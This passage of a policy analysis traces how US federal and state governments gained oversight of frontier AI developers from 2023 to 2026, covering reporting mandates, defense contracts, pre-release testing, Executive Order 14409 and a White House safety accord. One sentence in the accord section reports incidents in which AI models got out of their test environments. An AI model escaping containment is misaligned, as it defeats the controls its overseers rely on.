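Neither CCIA nor the Chamber mentioned nationalization, licensing or forced contracts, disputed BIS's legal authority, or complained about the criminal penalties. They also did not address the proposal's passage about BIS taking action to make AI models available to the defense industry, although Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* had quoted it for business readers before the comment period ended.

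One explanation for their silence is that BIS had asked specifically about the frequency of reports, the storage of data and the technical thresholds, and trade groups tend to answer the questions an agency asks. They also rarely accuse a regulator of planning a takeover. But CCIA and the Chamber did ask BIS to protect the reports from hackers, competitors and the public, and neither asked for a limit on how other agencies could use them. Such a limit would have been the obvious request if their members had feared that the government would use the reports to take control of their models.

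In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. The agreements gave officials more information than a quarterly emailed report would.

### Forecasts from inside the laboratories

The strongest contemporary evidence that anyone in the industry expected state control is a long series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired that spring. *Situational Awareness* predicted that the US government would start some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

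Aschenbrenner expected AI to automate AI research within a few years and then quickly produce systems far more capable than people. He believed such systems would decide wars, so national security officials would not leave them to start-ups. He also thought that the companies' security was too weak to stop China from stealing their work, and that only the government could protect it. He compared the change he expected in government attitudes to the early months of COVID-19, when governments went from indifference to drastic action within weeks.

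Leopold Aschenbrenner expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, not soldiers seizing a laboratory. He suggested that AI companies, cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture. Companies might join more or less voluntarily, as they had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. His forecast depended on AI's future capabilities, so it would have made almost as much sense if Biden had never used the Defense Production Act.

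The essays show that Aschenbrenner, a well-informed former insider, considered a government project likely while the mandate was in force, but they are not evidence that his former employers agreed. He was also arguing for much tighter security and closer government involvement, so he was partly describing the future he thought the country needed.

Altman has himself spoken about public ownership, though only after the period this section covers. In early 2026, while answering questions on X, he wrote that it had long seemed to him that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not look very likely.

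### Andreessen's meeting in May 2024

In May 2024, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz, met senior White House staff to discuss AI. Andreessen told the New York Times in January 2025 that the officials planned to make AI "a function of two or three large companies" under direct government control, with no start-ups. Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* quotes the interview at length. When Andreessen and Horowitz asked how anyone could ban open-source AI, given that it is just math and code, an official supposedly replied, "We classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War," and said the government would do the same to math or AI if necessary.

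Andreessen had told a similar story on Joe Rogan's podcast in November 2024. In that version, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, the officials said the matter was already settled and advised the investors not to start AI companies. When Rogan asked what you do after a meeting like that, Andreessen replied that you endorse Donald Trump.

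The two investors endorsed Trump in July 2024. Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, quotes them saying the future of their business was "literally at stake". But they described the White House more mildly on their own podcast that month. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes them complaining that officials thought they knew "that only a few companies will be able to field big models". In this account, officials were predicting that large models would cost too much for most companies, whereas in later versions they planned to prevent anyone else from competing.

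In July they were explaining why they opposed the president's party, and a plan to outlaw AI start-ups would have been their best argument, though they may have left out the worst details because the meeting was private. Perhaps an official predicted that the industry would have few companies and mentioned Cold War secrecy as a precedent, and Andreessen took both remarks as policy.

Andreessen also said little about the mandate when he explained his fear to the New York Times. He traced it to the government's treatment of cryptocurrency companies, which he accused officials of trying to destroy through lawsuits and the loss of bank accounts. He expected them to control AI mainly to suppress hate speech and misinformation. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* likewise promotes his warning that AI censorship is "a million times more dangerous" than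 censorship on social media. On January 30, 2024, four days after BIS sent its survey, he still discussed both the best and the worst parts of Biden's order with the economist Tyler Cowen (*Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, Cowen, 2024).

Two months before the meeting, Andreessen had joined a public argument about secrecy at OpenAI and the danger of foreign spies. Fortune (2024) reported that he had to clarify that he did not want the government to intervene. He was really attacking the secrecy of OpenAI and its supporters, some of whom he called "AI authoritarians". Investors were therefore already using the prospect of state intervention to argue against their rivals.

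In March 2026, days after the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic from defense work, the White House AI adviser David Sacks endorsed Andreessen's account and pointed out that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, reports that his post drew nearly 60 million views. Sacks had not worked in the Biden White House, so his endorsement is not independent evidence of what its officials said.

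### Altman's denial

Asked in December 2024 about Andreessen's account, Altman said, "I don't think it's true." He said he and other companies had met administration officials, but nobody had proposed letting only a few companies build AI in return for obedience. Altman was in a better position than Andreessen to know, because OpenAI would presumably have been one of the two or three companies allowed to build it. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reports the exchange.

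Altman had something to gain from denying Andreessen's claim. Start-ups had accused OpenAI of seeking rules that would protect it from competition, and a secret bargain with the White House would have proved them right. But he was not trying to protect Biden, since in the same interview he questioned whether the administration was competent enough to carry out such a plan and said it should have concentrated on building AI infrastructure. With Trump about to take office, agreeing with Andreessen would also have been an easy way to please the new president's allies, which makes Altman's denial more believable.

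His view of regulation had not changed much either. He still wanted safety rules for the most powerful systems, which would affect only OpenAI and a handful of other companies. This is hard to reconcile with a belief that the reporting mandate had been the first step toward losing his company.

### What Biden's officials said

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said his own conversation with Andreessen had a very different tone. As Sullivan recalled it in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Andreessen had urged him to think about the benefits of having the world run its AI applications on American technology, as well as the risks. Sullivan thought this was a fair point. His account makes it less likely that the whole White House had decided to shut down AI start-ups, though it does not establish what other officials said in May 2024.

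Sullivan also told Axios that private companies held so much capability that their relationship with government would need a "new model". This might be regulation and some government support, or "something more ambitious than that", and he said some of the smartest people he knew were working on the answer. A developer who heard this in January 2025 could reasonably have concluded that senior officials had considered much closer government involvement, although Sullivan had three days left in office and no power to bring it about.

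In a 2025 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Buchanan said that Biden's team had been building a foundation for a technology that would arrive after they left office. Klein summed up the administration's policy as voluntary except for the sharing of safety data, and Buchanan did not object. Buchanan said that officials should understand what they are doing before they act, and that it made sense to expect powerful AI soon without having a 14-point plan for 2027.

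In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a conversation recorded in late 2025, Schneider asked Buchanan what the government could do if it really tried. Buchanan said he wanted the military and intelligence agencies to adopt private companies' AI quickly, including on classified networks. He noted that the government had paid for nuclear weapons and space technology, while AI came almost entirely from private companies. He feared that the United States would repeat the mistake of Britain and France, which invented the tank but let Germany work out how to use it.

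In both interviews he was looking back and defending his record, and he had sounded firmer in January 2024, when he demanded that companies meet a safety "bar". But the administration's conduct supports the milder version. In his order, Biden had also asked the Commerce Department to study models with published weights. In July 2024, two months after Andreessen's meeting, the department recommended monitoring the risks of these models and advised against restricting them for now, which is nearly the opposite of the policy Andreessen says he heard.

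### From a military ban to Pentagon contracts

The developers' relations with the military did change quickly while the mandate was in force, and they went on changing after Trump revoked it.

| Date | Step | Status of the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2024 | OpenAI drops its general ban on military uses | Order in force, survey not yet sent |
| June 2024 | Anthropic announces exceptions to its usage rules for selected government agencies | In force |
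| November 4, 2024 | Meta opens its Llama models to US defense agencies and contractors | In force |
| November 7, 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon agree to supply Claude to intelligence and defense agencies | In force |
| December 4, 2024 | OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril agree to work on defenses against drones | In force |
| February 4, 2025 | Google drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance | Revoked 15 days earlier |
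| July 14, 2025 | The Pentagon announces contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI, a month after OpenAI's | Revoked almost six months earlier |

OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy 72 days after Biden's order and 16 days before the survey, so it could have been responding to the order but not to the survey. The new policy still banned developing or using weapons but allowed other military work. OpenAI said it was already helping the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, with tools to secure open-source software, and that the old wording had left it unclear whether such projects were allowed.

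Anthropic's work with the military also began under Biden. In Klein's *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, traces the company's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon to the summer of 2024. The exceptions Anthropic announced that June let approved agencies use Claude for purposes such as analyzing foreign intelligence. Its partnership with Palantir, which makes data software for the military, made Claude available to those agencies on classified systems.

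The partnerships of November and December followed the first national security memorandum on AI, which directed defense and intelligence agencies to adopt the technology faster. Jake Sullivan announced it on October 24, 2024 (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). Meta opened Llama to those agencies 11 days later, and Anthropic announced its deal three days after that. The companies must have started negotiating before the announcement, but after it they could expect the government to buy.

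Google's change reversed a promise it made in 2018, when thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each. By early 2026, OpenAI had also agreed to supply its models for classified military networks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026).

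### Other reasons to work with the military

The contracts brought in modest sums. Anthropic's was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2.5% of the company's annualized revenue of roughly $4 billion in July 2025. But a first contract can lead to larger ones, and a company that the Pentagon trusts with secrets may find it easier to sell to banks and hospitals. Money helps explain why the companies bid, but not why OpenAI changed its policy in January 2024, well before any large contract was on offer.

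Competition with China is a better explanation for several of the steps. Meta opened Llama to the Pentagon three days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older version of it. Google justified its new principles by citing global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead. This motive predates the mandate. In July 2023, Fortune's *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations* (2023) reported Andreessen's remark that AI policy conversations in Washington went very differently once someone mentioned China. The remark also shows why companies might exaggerate the motive, since officials liked that argument.

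Some executives also seem to have believed in working with the military. In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that democracies should use AI to gain a military advantage over authoritarian states. Anthropic's later conduct suggests that he meant it. In 2026, the company offered the Pentagon nearly everything it wanted, then accepted severe losses to keep two limits on the use of Claude. A company that worked with the military only out of fear would probably have given up those limits too.

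The change of president can explain only the later steps. Anthropic announced its partnership with Palantir two days after the election, which is too soon for Trump's victory to have caused it. OpenAI's deal with Anduril came a month after the vote, when both companies knew who would be in charge of the Pentagon. Fortune's *Sam Altman has 'changed his perspective' on Trump* (2025) described Altman's new attitude in January 2025, around the time Trump announced the Stargate data center project with OpenAI at the White House. Google changed its principles two weeks after the inauguration. It may have expected the new administration to reward defense work, or to object less than Biden's might have.

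### The test by revocation

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump issued another, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes it as having effectively ended the safety testing requirements. Google then gave up a seven-year-old pledge, and the Pentagon signed its largest contracts yet with AI developers. This suggests that the mandate was not the main reason for the companies' defense work, since some of them should otherwise have lost interest when it ended.

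The result counts against the mandate as a cause, but only moderately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's critics start out 20% sure that the mandate was the main reason it worked with the military. They think that its defense work would have continued after the revocation with probability 0.5 if they were right, because contracts and business relationships last, and with probability 0.9 if they were wrong. After seeing the work continue, they should revise their estimate to

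(0.20 × 0.5) / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.82 ≈ 12%

Trump's revocation canceled only the duty to report, and the government kept its other powers over the companies. A developer that feared those powers had as much reason to be useful to the government in February 2025 as in December 2024, and perhaps more, since the new president was less predictable. The revocation is therefore a better test of the mandate's effect than of the effect of state power in general.

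The order of events also doesn't show whether companies acted out of fear or enthusiasm. A company that expected Aschenbrenner's government project would want officials to choose it as a partner, so it would loosen its military policy, hire people with security clearances and sign defense contracts. A company that wanted customers, or hoped to keep the United States ahead of China, would do the same things in the same order. OpenAI's appointment of Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board in June 2024 is consistent with either motive. Board minutes or internal emails from late 2023 that discussed the mandate would be much better evidence than these public steps.

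## Voluntary agreements backed by possible compulsion

A government can often obtain through agreement what it has no clear power to order. When an official makes a request, the company weighs the burden of agreeing against what it might lose by refusing, such as a federal contract, an export license, or the chance to avoid a harsher rule. As James Baker observed of the Defense Production Act, officials may never have to invoke the power that makes the company agree.

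Such agreements are hard to challenge in court. A company can ask a judge to block an order, but it has little to contest once it has agreed to a request. The government avoids a ruling on whether it could have compelled the company, and the company avoids a public fight with an agency it will have to deal with again.

Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. Testing can save them from lawsuits and embarrassment, and government experts know things about codebreaking and biological weapons that private laboratories do not. Cooperation can therefore happen without government pressure, so the clearest sign of pressure is a company agreeing to something it had planned not to do.

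### The 2023 commitments and the testing agreements

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made safety commitments at the White House. They promised to have inside and outside experts test new models before release for dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks with the government and one another, and publish what their models could and could not do. Most of these promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

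The commitments carried no penalty of their own, although the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company whose public promises deceive consumers. When the companies made them, the White House announced that it was working on an executive order, so the companies knew that rules might come regardless of what they promised. Biden signed the order 101 days later. Its reporting mandate did not explicitly require safety tests, but these companies had already promised to run them.

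The voluntary commitments are only weak evidence of government pressure, because some of the companies were already doing much of what they promised. OpenAI, for example, had hired outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their release. The agreements let officials test the models themselves, while the mandate only let them read a company's account of its own tests. But the agreements did not require anyone to publish the results or cover the other frontier developers.

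The agreements continued after Trump canceled the mandate. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On May 5, 2026, the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined and that the two original agreements had new terms to fit Trump's AI policy. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman (2026) reports in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models.

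OpenAI and Anthropic kept cooperating for more than a year after the mandate ended, which fear of the mandate cannot explain. By 2026, companies might have been cooperating partly because they feared other government powers, since the three new companies joined about ten weeks after the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

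One was a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models". The order did not define the term, and the threshold would be secret.

The other was a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model they were building was likely to be covered. If so, they could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

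Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and that the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. A developer that gave the government a model on September 1 could let its partners use it on October 1, but the order would set no deadline for releasing it to everyone else.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tillipman traces this disclaimer to a dispute within Trump's circle. The White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in May but canceled it hours before, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. They objected that the draft would slow American companies in the race with China, and some feared that a voluntary review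 would become a licensing requirement. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that cut the government's access from 90 days to 30.

Biden cited the Defense Production Act in his order, but Trump cited no particular statute. Just Security argues that he would have needed one to make the review compulsory, and that courts would quickly have stopped him without one.

The disclaimer also covered only one section of the order, and another part preserved every power agencies already had. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Claude models offline. This went against the spirit of the disclaimer but did not break its terms.

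### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the next company with a powerful model to release. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and a source told Axios that it had started doing so before Anthropic's models went offline. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science policy, then asked OpenAI to release the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The source said officials stepped in because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like".

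OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. OpenAI described this more mildly in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It also wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against hackers.

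Sam Altman was blunter on X, where he called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. OpenAI changed that plan because officials asked. His post is valuable evidence because companies that cooperate with the government rarely leave a public record of what they wanted beforehand.

The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, so the limits lasted 12 days. The export order against Anthropic had lasted 18. If OpenAI had cared only about days of lost sales, and refusing meant risking an 18-day shutdown, agreeing would have made sense only if the chance of a shutdown was above

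12 / 18 ≈ 67%

That is a high probability for a measure the government had used once. But shutting down a model that customers already rely on does more damage than releasing it late. If a day of shutdown cost three times as much as a day of delay, the break-even probability would fall to

12 / (3 × 18) ≈ 22%

OpenAI could not know either length in advance, although Altman had told employees he hoped for a broad release within a couple of weeks. It also had less to gain from refusing than these figures suggest, because it wanted a say in the permanent framework officials were writing that summer, and it gave this as one of its reasons for agreeing.

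### A framework nobody outside can read

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. According to leaked details in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies can submit closed models, whose weights they keep to themselves, for government review under agreed security terms. The framework does not restrict open models once developers have released them. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

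*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of power in the presidency, sued to obtain it on September 1. In October, the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records and would release none. It did have to list them, and *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the list.

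The framework is seven pages long. Another 28 records are messages to AI laboratories naming the partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. They date from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited preview, to September 17, so officials were still clearing early users ten weeks after they approved the broad launch of GPT-5.6.

The government said it had taken the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. BIS had not planned to ask for customer lists in 2024, so in this respect officials learned more from the voluntary framework than from the compulsory mandate.

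Protect Democracy had also asked for records showing the framework's legal authority. The government pointed to a May 24 draft of the executive order, which included a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about its authority, and withheld that too. A developer's lawyers therefore cannot look up which powers the government thinks it could use if their client declined to take part. The withholding does not show that the framework is unlawful, because a voluntary program needs little legal authority.

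Some information that used to be public is also no longer published. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order.

### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

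The accord calls for four layers of checks, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

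The companies also agreed to make sure their models did not hack into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, but the text includes the possibility of eventual laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

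It had no deadlines either until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. The companies only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

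The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the assessment behind its exclusion from defense work. So Anthropic was discussing a voluntary pledge with an official who had already helped punish it for refusing a request. But the accord contains little that Anthropic would object to, since Amodei has called for a law requiring outside testing.

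### How a contract can replace a license

Tillipman thinks the pressure on developers comes mainly from government purchasing. Frontier developers already sell to federal agencies and want to sell more. The government is their largest potential customer, and it also writes the purchasing rules and decides who may bid. It can therefore make its tests a condition of doing business without issuing licenses.

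Congress could write such a condition into law, as it did when it required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to keep a separate version for the government. A president could also order agencies to add the condition to their contracts. After Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", the Energy Department told its contracting officers to add a clause on unbiased AI and warned that it could end a contract if a supplier did not comply.

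An agency can apply the same pressure on its own. Suppose it scores bids for a chatbot out of 100 and gives ten points to companies whose models have been through the government's tests. A company that skips the tests can still bid, but it has to beat rivals that took them by more than ten points on everything else. If most bidders take the tests, the agency can make the tests compulsory with little protest. Tillipman's example is FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies and became a practical requirement for selling to them, and Congress later wrote it into law.

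The pressure can also reach companies that don't sell directly to the government. A defense contractor that uses a developer's model may have to promise the government certain things about the model, and will want the same promises from the developer.

The prospect of contracts does not always decide what a developer does. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business to keep two limits on the use of Claude. As far as the public record shows, agencies also have not yet made the 2026 framework a condition of purchase. For OpenAI in June, the recent example of the export order was probably a more urgent worry.

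### Why the companies welcomed the order

Within days, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to its covered models, and Altman posted that Trump had struck the right balance. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google described the order as an important step.

The companies had good reasons to cooperate besides fear. The framework did not exist yet, and the order directed agencies to design it with developers. Cooperation was also the companies' best argument against a compulsory system whose terms they could not influence. The order also cut the review period by two thirds, which gave the industry much of what it had asked for.

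Just Security suggests a competitive motive. If the leading companies help the government decide which models need special handling and who may use them early, they can strengthen their position against smaller rivals. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. A company that expects to pass such evaluations easily may gain from them, even if it sincerely thinks they are needed for safety.

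Whatever their motives, the companies' praise on June 2 is poor evidence of how they saw the arrangement later, because it came before the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models and before OpenAI learned that officials wanted to approve its customers one by one.

### Licensing or ordinary cooperation?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It says the administration now sets the standards for powerful models and decides who gets them early and when the public may have them. It warns that a president could clear one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. The center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict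 models, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

Adam Conner, who wrote that article, makes a similar case in Lawfare. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The criticism extends beyond Trump's opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, calls the result an involuntary system of preapproval and cites the limits on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

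In May, before Trump signed the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued instead for voluntary cooperation. Developers were already letting CAISI test their models. The institute said they could agree to share unusually capable ones a few weeks before release, which would give officials time to find threats and prepare without a new law. It preferred this to a formal power to block releases because it expected later administrations to abuse that power.

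This description fits the testing agreements, and it would have fit the order if agencies had followed the text. It fits the release of GPT-5.6 much less well, because OpenAI not only shared its model early but also held back a finished product until officials agreed to let most customers have it. In July, the head of BIS told Congress that the bureau had "tools" to use against companies that stayed outside the voluntary process.

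Still, the arrangement differs from a license because a developer that releases a model without approval breaks no law. To act against that developer, the government has to use another power, which may fail in court. The arrangement also gives the government little power over a company that publishes its weights or over a Chinese laboratory. But it comes close to a license for a company with a closed model, foreign users and federal contracts, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

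It may give those companies less procedural protection than a license would. A licensing law would normally give an applicant published standards, a deadline for a decision and a right to appeal. Under the order, a developer cannot see the NSA's threshold, and the order gives it no right to challenge a designation in court.

A company could test how voluntary the framework is by releasing a covered model without telling the government. No leading developer is known to have done this, but outsiders might not be able to tell if one had, because the threshold for coverage is classified.

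### What each system tells the government

Two states have passed conventional reporting laws, with written duties and fines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

| | 2023 mandate | 2026 framework | California | New York |
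|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; owners of large clusters | Developers of closed models that volunteer | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Large developers with revenue above $500 million |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures, test results | The model itself, and lists of possible early users | Reports of serious safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Reports of safety incidents |
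| When | One survey; BIS proposed quarterly reports | Up to 30 days before release to other partners | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; risk summaries about every three months | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison | None in the order | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both states also require large developers to publish their safety plans. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own plan, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. This goes further than the September accord, although a developer can still choose a plan that is easy to follow.

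California uses the same computing threshold as Biden did, so its rules for releasing a frontier model miss capable models trained with less computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has written that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were below that threshold. The NSA's tests avoid this problem for hacking because they measure what a model can do, but the order does not extend them to biological weapons or other dangers.

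The federal framework gives officials the closest look at new models, but it is the only one of these systems with no written penalty. Federal officials can test a covered model before anyone outside the company uses it and help decide who sees it first, while the states mostly learn of problems after they happen. That access depends on each company's continued agreement. California can sue a developer that stops filing incident reports, because the law requires them. If a developer leaves the federal framework, officials must either let it go or use a power that no judge has yet approved for the purpose.
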